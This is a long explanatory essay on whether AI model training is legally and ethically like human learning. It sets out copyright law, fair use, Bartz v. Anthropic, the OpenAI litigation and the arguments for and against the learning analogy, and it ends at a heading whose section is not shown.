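# Does machine learning resemble human learning closely enough to matter in law and ethics?

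## What training does, what copyright protects and how the comparison is used

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request, get their abilities from training on very large collections of existing works, many of them under copyright. Developers gathered most of those works without asking the owners, and authors, artists and publishers have brought dozens of lawsuits over this. A person doesn't need an author's permission to learn from a book, and developers argue, among other things, that training a model on a work is relevantly like a person learning from it, so the law should judge the two alike. This argument is known as the learning analogy. A federal judge in California accepted a version of it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), but the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, rejected it in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence,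 Part 3* (2025). Whether the analogy holds depends partly on what happens inside a computer during training and partly on what copyright forbids.

### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as numbers and produces a list of probabilities for the next piece of text. How it does this depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training changes. In a simple example from the Copyright Office, 2x + 5 and 4x + 7 have the same structure but different parameters, so they usually give different results for the same x. A modern model has billions of parameters. Before training they are random, so the model's output is meaningless.

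Suppose the training data includes *Pride and Prejudice*, and training has reached a line that begins "There are few people in England, I suppose". Software splits the line into tokens, the units that a language model processes and predicts. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens for "There are few", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "people", which comes next in the novel. Call the probability of "people" p, and say it is 0.05.

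The loss, a measure of how badly the model did, is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave "people" a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches 0. At p = 0.05 it is 3.00. To complete the step, the training software works out how the loss would change if each parameter went up a little, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, a parameter w becomes w − η × (∂L/∂w), where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to w, and η, the learning rate, is a number small enough to keep the shift slight. If the model now gives "people" a probability of 0.06, the loss has fallen to 2.81.

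The same calculation applies to every token in the line except the first, which has nothing before it, and the losses add up. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss on a passage is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to that exact passage. If the probability of each of ten tokens rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the ten-token passage becomes about six times as probable. Training on any single text therefore raises the probability of that text's particular wording.

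But the same parameters are used for every text in the collection, and other books continue the same three words differently. The Copyright Office pairs Austen's line with one from a Lemony Snicket novel, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book". A training step on Snicket's line raises the probability of "sights", and because the probabilities must sum to 1, the probability of at least one other word must fall. Over an enormous number of steps, the parameter changes that last tend to be those that help with many texts, such as changes that capture grammar, common facts or the usual shape of a story. Developers want this result, which they call generalization, meaning good performance on cases that were not in the training data. The same procedure can also leave the model able to reproduce particular passages exactly or almost exactly, which is called memorization. How often that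 happens has to be measured, and the parties dispute it.

Diffusion image generators are trained in the same loop on a different task. The software adds random noise to a captioned picture, the model predicts the noise, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to improve the prediction.

The parameters stay fixed after training. To produce text, a program feeds the user's prompt through the model, picks a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorization for lawyers, gives the example of the prompt "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. The model produces only the probabilities, and the program uses a separate sampling rule to pick the token, often with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to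 different answers.

Computer scientists called this kind of process learning long before there were lawsuits about it. Arthur Samuel of IBM popularized the phrase "machine learning" with a 1959 paper on a program that got better at checkers. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gave the standard definition, under which a program learns from experience if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with that experience. The definition covers only results, so a program can satisfy it just by storing data. One of Samuel's two methods, which he named rote learning, saved board positions with their scores and looked them up later. The other adjusted the weights in a scoring formula, which is closer to the training step described above. A model can therefore "learn" in the engineers' sense by storing, generalizing or both. A court can't tell from the word which of these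 took place, or whether the difference should matter in copyright law.

### Datasets, parameters and outputs

A lawyer has much more to examine when a model is trained than when a person learns from a novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the making and use of a generative model into eight stages, from the writing of the original works to the user's prompt and later adjustments. The comparison with human learning only requires distinguishing between the copies that make up the dataset, the trained parameters, and the outputs.

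Developers make the first copies when they download works for a dataset, and they make more when they move the works between storage systems, convert them to other formats and sort them into filtered subsets. They copy the works again when they load the dataset onto fast storage for training, and the software makes further, brief copies as it feeds the works to the model in batches. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo this copying. The Copyright Office found that assembling a dataset in this way "clearly" involves the owner's right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute it.

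The trained parameters are a file of numbers that nobody can read as text. Whether the file still counts as a copy of some of the training works is disputed. The Copyright Office thinks this depends on whether the model has retained a substantial amount of protected expression from the work at issue. The answer matters to people who had no part in the training, because anyone who downloads a model copies its parameters.

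Each output has to be assessed separately, because one may be a near-exact replica of a film still and the next may resemble nothing in the dataset. A company can also filter out recognizable passages before they reach the user, but as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, such a filter doesn't change the model's parameters. The absence of copied outputs is therefore weak evidence about what the parameters contain.

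The law may treat dataset copies, parameters and outputs differently, so a developer can be liable for one but not another. A company might train on lawfully made copies and still release a model that reproduces song lyrics. It might also infringe by copying works for training, even if the resulting model reproduces none of them. The learning analogy also fits some of these better than others. The nearest human counterpart to the parameters is what a reader remembers, and the nearest to an output is what the reader later writes or says. Dataset copies have no counterpart in ordinary reading, because a reader normally uses a copy that somebody else made.

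### What copyright covers

United States copyright law gives the owner of a work a closed list of six exclusive rights, set out in section 106 of title 17 of the U.S. Code: to reproduce the work in copies, to prepare derivative works such as translations and film versions, to distribute copies to the public, to perform the work publicly, to display it publicly and, for sound recordings, to perform it publicly by digital transmission. The list does not include reading, studying or remembering a work, or being influenced by it. People who read a book in a library therefore need no exception to copyright.

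Reproduction is the right that matters most for training. In its report on the 1976 Copyright Act, a House of Representatives committee explained that reproducing a work means producing a material object that duplicates or imitates it in a fixed form. The committee added that copying a substantial part is enough to infringe, and that even an imitation that departs widely from the original infringes if it takes the author's "expression" and not merely the author's "ideas".

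Copyright protects the particular form of a work. Under section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's copyright title, protection never extends to an "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes or illustrates it. Facts are also unprotected. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as its example. A novelist who admires a rival's thriller may borrow the premise of a murder on a snowbound train, the unreliable narrator and the short chapters. Copying the rival's paragraphs can infringe copyright, and so can following the plot too closely, scene by scene, in different words. There is no sharp boundary between premise and paragraph, so courts draw the line case by case. The distinction between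 ideas and expression helps the learning analogy because much of what people learn from books is unprotected.

A copy must also be fixed in a material form. *17 U.S.C. § 101. Definitions* requires an embodiment stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". The House committee meant this to exclude images that appear briefly on a screen or are held for a moment in a computer's memory. The Copyright Office compares two appeals court decisions on how long a copy must last. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit held that a program was fixed when it stayed in working memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors with it. In 2008 the Second Circuit found no fixation when a television stream passed through a buffer in pieces that lasted no more than 1.2 seconds. The brief copies that a computer makes while training a model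 on batches of text could count as fixed or not, depending on the hardware and software.

By contrast, the requirement is very loose about the kind of material. According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, it makes no difference whether the work takes the form of words, numbers, sounds or pictures, or whether a person needs a machine to perceive it. A JPEG file stores a photograph as numerical coefficients and is still a copy of it. Consisting of numbers therefore does not by itself keep a model from being a copy.

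Even a clear reproduction may be lawful if it is fair use, the defence on which AI developers in the United States mainly rely. Section 107 of the U.S. Code's copyright title tells courts to consider at least four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. Google's scanning of whole books to build a searchable index passed this test.
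2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Copying from a novel is harder to excuse than copying from a directory.
3. **The amount and substantiality of the portion used.** Training usually takes entire works, which counts against the developer but does not decide the matter, since Google's index also needed entire books.
4. **The effect on the market for the work or on its value.** This covers lost sales and lost licence fees. It may also cover market dilution, a newer theory on which a flood of AI-made works harms the market for the originals even if none of them infringes.

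No formula combines the four fair use factors. The House committee, in its notes to the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008), called the doctrine "an equitable rule of reason" and thought it could not be given a general definition. The defendant has to prove fair use. The learning analogy is usually raised under the first factor, as a reason to regard training as productive and transformative.

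### The learning analogy as an argument

When the Copyright Office asked for public comments in 2023, Meta wrote that the process behind generative AI "is similar to human learning". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the same comparison, and contrasted it with merely piecing together existing content. The best-known academic version is *Fair Learning* (2021), by the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. They argue that people, like machines, often copy expression when all they want is the ideas in it, and that such copying is frequently fair. Laid out in steps, the common argument is this:

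1. People may learn from published works without the owners' permission.
2. Training a model is like human learning in the respects that justify this freedom.
3. So developers may train models on published works without the owners' permission.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which combines a factual claim, that training and human learning share some feature, with a claim about reasons, that this feature is part of why people may learn freely. The argument needs both. For example, artificial neural networks adjust the strengths of connections, and brains do something comparable. Even if the likeness were complete, it would imply nothing about copyright, because nobody justifies the freedom to read by how brains work. People would be just as free to read if their brains worked quite differently.

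The claim that training is like learning covers several arguments, each based on a different reason for letting people learn freely and each needing different support. One good reason is that people mostly take away ideas and facts, which belong to everyone. This would apply to a model too if its parameters hold mostly ideas and facts, and only evidence about models can show whether they do. Another possible reason is that readers who go on to write seldom do much damage to the sales of the books that taught them. To extend this reason to models, a developer would need evidence about markets, and the model's inner workings would hardly matter. A third reason is respect for a person's freedom of thought. Measuring memorization or sales couldn't extend this reason to models. Someone would have to argue that a model has such a freedom, or that the people who build and use it exercise theirs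 through it.

Critics of the analogy face the same demand. Models run on silicon, have no childhood and read faster than any person, but a difference counts against the second premise only if it bears on a reason for the freedom to learn. The Copyright Office objects that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that works at superhuman speed and scale. The undisputed difference in speed matters to copyright if free learning was acceptable partly because human learners are slow and few of them become serious competitors. The law professor Robert Brauneis, whom the Office quotes, makes that argument when he writes that training "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". This is a claim about why the law is structured as it is, and a defender of the analogy can contest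 it while accepting that models are faster.

Refuting the second premise would not show that training is unlawful either. It would remove one argument for fair use, but courts would still have to weigh the four factors on other grounds.

The first premise is plainly true of reading, which section 106 does not restrict, but it is not true in general of copying in order to learn. The Copyright Office observes that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in the library for the sake of an education. In 1976 the House committee declined to exempt educational copying as such, and its notes to the U.S. Code reproduce classroom guidelines that groups of educators, authors and publishers had negotiated. As a safe minimum, a teacher could hand out copies of a complete article or story of less than 2,500 words, as long as the copying did not substitute for buying books.

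So how much the analogy can justify depends on whether it starts from the freedom to read or the freedom to copy in order to learn. The freedom to read covers at most the adjustment of the parameters, and a developer still has to justify the dataset copies in some other way. Lemley and Casey start from the freedom to copy, which does cover the dataset. But people are free to copy in order to learn only in some cases, and a court would have to decide whether copying millions of whole books is one of them.

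## The view that training is learning and should be as free as reading

*Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) was the first court ruling on copying books to train a language model, and it favored the developer. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared the model to a person who reads in order to write. Lemley and Casey had already defended machine learning on a different ground, that copyright owners have no right to the ideas in their works. Most of the arguments for the learning analogy come from Alsup and these two scholars.

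### The reader who wants to write

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later spent many millions of dollars on print books, which its contractors cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. It kept all the files in a central library and drew its training sets from it.

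The authors themselves compared training to human learning. They argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they could therefore forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because authors have no power to stop people from learning from their books. Readers may have to pay to get a book, but Alsup wrote that charging them again each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in new writing would be "unthinkable".

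The authors also argued that Anthropic's models had memorized the creative parts of their books along with the facts and ideas. For the ruling, Alsup assumed they were right and that each trained model could have reproduced the books almost word for word. He still found for Anthropic, reasoning that someone who memorized the modern classics for their exceptional prose, and then wrote in a blend of their styles, would not infringe copyright. If the models contained copies, those copies served a transformative purpose and no user ever saw them. A developer who relies on Alsup therefore doesn't have to prove that models retain only ideas.

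Finally, the authors objected that computers should not be free to do everything people do. They cited a Delaware decision against a company that had used a legal research system to train a rival tool for finding court opinions. Alsup replied that the Delaware tool wrote nothing new, whereas Claude did. Alsup's reply addresses the precedent better than the objection, because it explains how Claude's purpose differs from a book's but gives no separate reason why a freedom people have should extend to a machine.

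Alsup concluded that the training was "quintessentially transformative". Like "any reader aspiring to be a writer", he wrote, the models trained on books to create something different rather than replace them. He thought copying whole books was reasonable because everyone agreed that a model needs billions of words and the public saw none of the copied text. Only the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, favoured the authors, because he accepted that Anthropic had chosen their books for the quality of the expression.

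Alsup made his other comparison in response to the authors' prediction that models like Claude would bring an explosion of competing works. He assumed the prediction was correct, but answered that the authors might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce competitors. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works and doesn't protect authors from competition. Much of this is right. A crime novelist who loses readers to a former student has no claim against the student, however much the student learned from the novelist's books, unless the student copied protected expression. Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court criticized the schoolchildren comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, though he too found training highly transformative.

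### What Anthropic still had to pay for

The writers who sued Anthropic never alleged that Claude had given a user infringing text. Anthropic used software to filter Claude's output before it reached users, and Alsup said more than once that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. His ruling therefore does little to help a company whose chatbot reproduces song lyrics.

Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's library of pirated books as a separate use that needed its own justification, because the company had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them. He found no such justification. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book that was for sale, even if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it, but he did not rest the decision on that. He found the scanning of print books lawful because Anthropic had bought them and each file replaced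 a destroyed paper copy. These rulings are consistent with comparing training to reading, since someone who steals a novel may learn from it freely and still owe the bookshop for the theft.

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled for $1.5 billion. He gave the deal preliminary approval on September 25, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*, 2025). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled all 53 objections and gave final approval on July 20, 2026 (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Anthropic was paying for piracy, so the sum does not measure what a licence to train would cost. The settlement also kept the training ruling from reaching an appeals court, so it remains one trial judge's decision,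 which other judges may follow or ignore.

### Access to ideas

Unlike Alsup's argument, the one in Lemley and Casey's *Fair Learning* (2021) doesn't depend on a likeness between models and readers. Copyright leaves ideas free for the public to use, but those ideas are contained in somebody's expression. A person can usually read a printed book without copying it, while a computer has to copy the whole work to extract anything from it. An owner who can forbid that copy can therefore block the machine's access to ideas that the owner doesn't own.

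Lemley and Casey give the example of a photograph containing a stop sign. The developer of a self-driving car wants the car to recognize stop signs and doesn't care about the lighting or composition, the parts that copyright protects. They propose that when someone copies a work to reach and use its unprotected parts, courts should presume that the first fair use factor favours the copier. They think the copying should be fair even if the work is a novel and the developer copies all of it. Market harm would outweigh this only if the use interfered directly with the work's core market, and the loss of possible fees for training licences would not be enough.

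The main precedent for this view is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted its video games to run on Sega's console, so it copied large parts of Sega's software to find out how the console communicated with a game. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional elements, which copyright doesn't protect.

Lemley and Casey add a practical argument. A training set may contain works by millions of owners, many of whom nobody could identify, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work. They expect that a right to refuse would bring most owners no money, and would either stop the training or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that already hold enough data. Their argument is more convincing for photographs and web pages than for books from large publishers. According to Alsup, Anthropic asked major publishers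 about licences in 2024 and then let the conversations lapse, while another large technology company soon reached a deal with one of them.

The proposal would also give people more freedom than they have now. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files. Lemley and Casey think this copying was a plausible candidate for fair use because the scientists wanted the data, not the prose. Giving people and machines the same rule answers the complaint that the law would favour machines. It also makes *Fair Learning* partly an argument for changing the law, since a developer can't defend copying by saying that people may already do the same if courts have held that people may not.

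Lemley and Casey limit their rule to those who copy a work for its unprotected parts. They think fair use is a much harder question when a developer wants the expression itself, as when training a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande. Such training might still be lawful, since people learn music by singing other people's songs, but the resulting songs could compete with hers. Lemley and Casey were writing in 2021, before ChatGPT, and most of their examples are systems that recognize things. They did discuss programs that generate language, and thought developers needed text for these programs to show how people put words together, not for any author's particular phrasing.

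The record in *Bartz* is evidence against that description, at least for Anthropic. Alsup found that the company valued books like the plaintiffs' for their creative expression, especially "good writing" of the sort that "an editor would approve of". The training, which Alsup called spectacularly transformative, may therefore be one of the harder cases under Lemley and Casey's rule. The outcome would depend largely on whether such writing consists of general technique that anyone may use or of choices that belong to particular authors.

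### Outside the courts

In a speech on AI policy in Washington on July 23, 2025, President Trump said that people who read a book or an article gain knowledge from it without violating copyright or having to make a deal with the publisher, and that AI should be able to use the same pool of knowledge. He said that copying or plagiarizing an article would still be wrong, but that paying for every work was not doable and China wasn't doing it.

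These are different arguments, and only the one about reading depends on the learning analogy. If learning from published works is free by right, developers owe nothing even where payment would be easy. If payment is merely impractical, Congress could set a standard fee, or owners could license their works through a collective body, as songwriters do. Competition with China might be a reason to help American developers, but it would be just as good a reason if models learned completely differently from people. The administration has since taken OpenAI's side in court, as Richer (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

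### The OpenAI litigation

The case is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases came together in Stein's court, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

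The book plaintiffs include the Guild and thirteen authors, among them John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. They are suing over 212 books, mostly fiction, and want to represent a wider class of authors. Their cases concern older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. The news plaintiffs are the *Times*, the *Daily News* group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, *The Intercept* and the publisher Ziff Davis. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

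In its brief on the books, OpenAI (2026) compares training with studying for an exam. A student takes a practice exam, marks it with an answer key, thinks about the mistakes and does better on the next one. Each practice exam corresponds to a training step, and the real exam to text that OpenAI keeps out of training. OpenAI judges this stage of training mainly by how well the model predicts that text.

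This is good evidence of OpenAI's aim, because a company that wanted to store books would have little reason to test its models on text they hadn't stored. It is weaker evidence of what the models retained, because a student can understand a subject and still know some of the practice questions by heart. OpenAI concedes that nothing in this stage of training lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a copyrighted passage that many websites quote, so the model may memorize either. The company tries to limit the damage by removing duplicates from the data, training the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering their output.

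OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 instances of text copied from the 212 books, 12 of them 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert sent the models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied a passage from one of the books and told the model to continue it. The longest unbroken match was 1,899 words of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 percent of the novel. The conversation logs support OpenAI's position that ordinary users hardly ever receive copied text, the point that mattered most to Alsup. But OpenAI filtered those outputs, so the logs are weak evidence of what the parameters hold. The results from the authors' expert show only the minimum amount of text that can be extracted, since other prompts might have drawn out more.

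Microsoft (2026) relies on the *Sega* decision, as Lemley and Casey do. It describes training as reverse engineering, with language in place of a games console. On this account, the developer copies books to learn what makes expression possible, such as grammar, the relations between concepts and the features of a style, none of which anyone owns. But Alsup pointed out that Accolade bought its game cartridges and copied them solely to learn what a compatible game required. OpenAI downloaded books for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from Library Genesis, a pirate site. It asks Stein to treat the downloading as part of training, and says that, unlike Anthropic, it never built a general library.

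Comparing a model to a reader is easiest to defend for news. OpenAI writes in its brief on the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that a model draws on what it "has read" and answers in its own words. A newspaper can't own the fact that the Giants won the pennant in 1951, and a rival reporter may retell its scoop in different words. Much of what makes a news article valuable is therefore free for anyone to take. That isn't true of Grisham's thrillers, which people buy for the story and the way he tells it.

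The plaintiffs call all this unlicensed copying for products that compete with their own. The *Times* argues that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* don't apply because the authors in those cases never showed that a model's outputs competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations moved for summary judgment, asking Stein to decide without a trial, PPC Land reported. The book authors filed their own motion the same day. According to the Authors Guild's summary, they want him to hold that the companies infringed by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other.

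On November 6, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, in which outsiders advise the court. Publishers, record companies, and actors' and screenwriters' unions support the plaintiffs. Technology groups support OpenAI and Microsoft, as do the American Library Association and Authors Alliance, which serve readers and writers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. According to Rijo, it thinks training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not. Stein had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote on November 11, 2026.

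### What its defenders have to show

A developer that relies on Lemley and Casey has to show that its models take ideas and general patterns from books, and little or none of the expression. The developer's intentions can't settle this. Alsup, following the Supreme Court, judged Anthropic by what it did with the books, regardless of its intent. The evidence has to come from the models: how much text they store, how much of it anyone can extract, and whether they write well because of patterns common to many books or because of particular authors' choices. A developer that relies on Alsup can admit that its models memorize text, but must keep that text from reaching users.

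Defenders also need a reason for people's freedom to learn that applies to machines. Alsup's objection to charging for a book each time someone rereads or remembers it is persuasive for people, partly because collecting the charge would require monitoring their thoughts. A company could pay once for each book in its training set without such monitoring. Lemley and Casey's reason applies to machines more easily, because anyone may use ideas that belong to the public by any means. But it covers only ideas, so it fails to the extent that models take expression.

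The freedom might instead belong to the people who use the models. By OpenAI's count, more than a billion people use its models, and many of them want to learn what published works contain. Defenders who argue this still have to explain why a person's freedom to learn from books includes having a company copy millions of books on that person's behalf.

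## The view that training is copying and the comparison misleads

In the United States, a student who wants to learn from a novel may buy or borrow it, but may not photocopy the whole book. Critics of the learning analogy ask why a developer should be allowed more. They often add that models take expression from books as well as ideas, and that a company building a product is not a learner. These three objections are independent. The objection to copying would apply even if models learned exactly as people do. The objection about expression depends on evidence about models, and the one about companies depends on why people are allowed to learn freely.

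### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the analogy on May 9, 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, but it did not conclude that all training is unlawful. In its view, how transformative training is depends on what the developer does with the model. For example, training a language model on books and social media posts is highly transformative if the model only helps to moderate content, while training an image model on a cartoon series so that it can draw the characters is hardly transformative.

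The Office sees no reason to let a computer copy what a student could not legally copy. It also contrasts people's imperfect memories with the perfect copies and superhuman speed of AI training. The contrast between copies and memories is weaker than it looks, because the perfect copies are in the dataset, and a reader's books are perfect copies too. A fair comparison would be between the reader's memory and the model's parameters, and the Office itself says that people dispute how much of the training data the parameters retain. The point about speed is sounder, but it mainly concerns competition with authors, which was also Judge Chhabria's concern when he criticized the schoolchildren comparison in *Kadrey*.

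The Office said that a final version would follow soon. Shortly after the release, the Trump administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to suspend a lower court's order that lets Perlmutter stay. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) wrote afterwards that the decision could lead to formal publication, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even a final report would not bind the courts, though it might persuade them. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the administration has taken a different position from the Office in the OpenAI litigation, urging courts to judge training separately from what a model later produces.

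### Copying in order to learn

*Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024) gives the fullest account of what human learners may and may not copy. One of Brauneis's examples is a novel by Rachel Louise Snyder, who is suing OpenAI and Meta. He could not lawfully photocopy a library's copy to study at home, even if he swore truthfully that nothing he wrote would ever resemble it. Many other countries allow such private copies but collect a levy on copying equipment and blank media and pass the money to authors and copyright owners.

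Even copying for teaching is only partly protected. Three academic publishers sued Georgia State University for giving students excerpts from books, and after more than a decade of litigation a federal court ruled that 37 of 48 excerpts were fair use and 11 were not. Copying one chapter, 6.25 percent of a book, was fair, but copying two chapters, 12.5 percent of another book, was not. Copying 1.58 percent of a research handbook was also unfair, largely because the publisher could show demand for licensed excerpts. The university never argued that it could copy whole books, which AI developers do for commercial products.

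Defenders of AI training sometimes say that journalists at *The New York Times* never paid Ernest Hemingway's estate for learning to write short, sharp sentences. Brauneis replies that some of them surely did pay, by buying a Hemingway novel. But they were paying for a copy, and the price didn't depend on what they learned. A journalist who borrowed the novel or bought it second-hand could have learned just as much without giving the estate anything extra. The comparison with human readers therefore counts against downloading books from pirate sites, but it doesn't show that a developer who has bought a copy owes a further fee for training.

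Buying a copy doesn't always make further copying lawful, however. Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, cites MP3.com, which bought thousands of CDs and copied them to its servers so that people who owned the same CDs could listen from anywhere. A court held in 2000 that the copying infringed copyright. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against ReDigi, a marketplace for "used" music files. People may resell a CD, but the court held that sending a file over the internet makes a new copy. Bruni concludes that courts don't excuse digital copying merely because it imitates something people may do with physical objects. On this view, calling training "reading" makes the copying look like mere preparation and shifts the court's attention to the outputs.

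The MP3.com and ReDigi decisions are good evidence that an analogy alone won't excuse a copy. They are weaker evidence that training infringes copyright, because both companies delivered the music itself to listeners, while nobody reads a developer's training copies. A court could follow both decisions and still find that training is fair use.

In *Unfair Learning*, Atkinson (2026) turns the analogy against the developers, arguing that the legal arguments for fair use and eight further arguments all apply at least as well to people. If a company may download any book without paying because its model will learn from it, a student should be able to do the same, and hardly anyone would need to pay for a copyrighted work. In the University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, a summary for the general public, Atkinson challenges readers to name the legal argument that would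 stop an ordinary person from copying this way.

Lemley and Casey partly answer Atkinson's challenge. They would let people copy more than they can now, but not where the copying directly harms a work's core market, and a student who copies a textbook takes away the kind of sale its publisher depends on. A developer's copy doesn't replace a reader's purchase in that way. But the challenge is hard to answer when the developer could have bought the book and downloaded a pirated file instead, because the publisher then loses a sale to the developer.

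### Reading by machine

The usual reply to all these arguments is that a machine can't read without copying. *Fair Learning* makes this point about training sets, and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, told the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2020 that "to read is not to infringe". The argument is that because a person may read a borrowed book without owing anyone anything, a computer should be free to process one, and fair use should excuse the necessary copies as a technicality. Brauneis calls this idea "perceptual parity".

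Needing to make a copy doesn't by itself excuse making it. MP3.com also needed its server copies to stream the songs. Brauneis also points out that reading a pirated book doesn't infringe copyright, so if processing counts as reading, a developer could train on pirated files too. Treating developers like readers would exempt them from rules that still bind human learners who want a copy.

Brauneis therefore proposes a test under which a machine is merely reading if it does no more than a person could do by seeing or hearing a work without keeping a copy. Copyright regulates copying and distribution much more strictly than performance and display, and it does not restrict private performances. Brauneis thinks this is largely because people forget most of what they see and hear. If everyone could replay a song perfectly after hearing it once, a private performance would be worth as much as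 a recording, and the law would probably restrict it.

Brauneis thinks training fails the test. GPT-4 apparently processed about 10 trillion words in three months. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to read that much. Dividing the work among many readers wouldn't help much, because they would need lasting copies to analyse the texts consistently. Training an image generator can involve making 25 or more recognizable copies of each picture, with increasing amounts of noise. These may not last long enough to count as copies in law, but Brauneis takes them as evidence that the machine is doing what people could do only with a copy in hand.

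This is a better answer to the machine-reading argument than the photocopier example, since it explains why a copy that nobody looks at might still matter. But Brauneis infers the law's purpose from its structure, which could have other explanations. Congress may have left private performances alone because nobody could police what people sing at home. The law also lets people with extraordinary memories read as freely as anyone else. Brauneis calls the comparison "not an easy question" and concludes only that training is probably not equivalent to reading.

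Even if the objection to copying succeeds, it does not restrict the learning itself. Brauneis accepts this in discussing remedies. If training infringes, he would exclude the value of a model's outputs from the damages unless those outputs were substantially similar to a work in the training data. Authors who also object to the learning need a right that covers more than copying. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, an essay in a Northwestern University law journal, proposes a new exclusive right to license AI training, which would give copyright owners a share of the revenue. That right would apply whether or not a machine can read without copying.

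### Expression as well as ideas

The Copyright Office also rejects the argument that training is a non-expressive use, one that analyses works without conveying their expression to a human audience. It observes that developers train language models on examples hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so the models absorb how authors choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The Office calls this "the essence of linguistic expression". Developers of image models could use pictures from security cameras or street-mapping cars, but they often prefer stock photography because attractive training images lead to attractive output.

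Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, goes further in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, disputing the claim that a machine learns only uncopyrightable information about the works it processes. She argues that the model encodes the works token by token and relies on them to generate its output, and that an image generator likewise learns to reconstruct particular training pictures.

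Charlesworth is right that training uses the exact wording of a text, in order, rather than a summary of its facts. But later training on other texts changes the same parameters, so a work can influence a model without remaining recoverable from it. The word "encoded" describes both a novel that a model can reproduce and one that slightly improved the model's grammar. Showing that a model has encoded a particular novel in a sense that matters to copyright therefore requires testing it.

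The word "expression" causes similar trouble. Brauneis separates three meanings:

- **Constitutive expression** consists of the choices that make up a work, such as its words and sentence structures. Training uses these, but so does a journalist who picks up short sentences from Hemingway.
- **Actionable expression** is what a later work must take in order to infringe. Brauneis thinks that models and human authors both take this only rarely.
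- **Felt expression** is the effect of a work on someone who can enjoy it or be moved by it. Only people respond to works in this way.

The Office's argument shows that models absorb expression in the constitutive sense, which is enough to refute developers who say that training extracts only facts. But it doesn't distinguish models from people, who also learn from how authors express things. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI case, the law professor Sag (2026) objects that talk of models "absorbing" expressive value is vague, and argues that courts should look at what models produce under realistic conditions. To answer Sag, critics would need evidence that models retain much more of particular works than readers do, or that models write by recombining protected passages.

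### Whether anyone is learning

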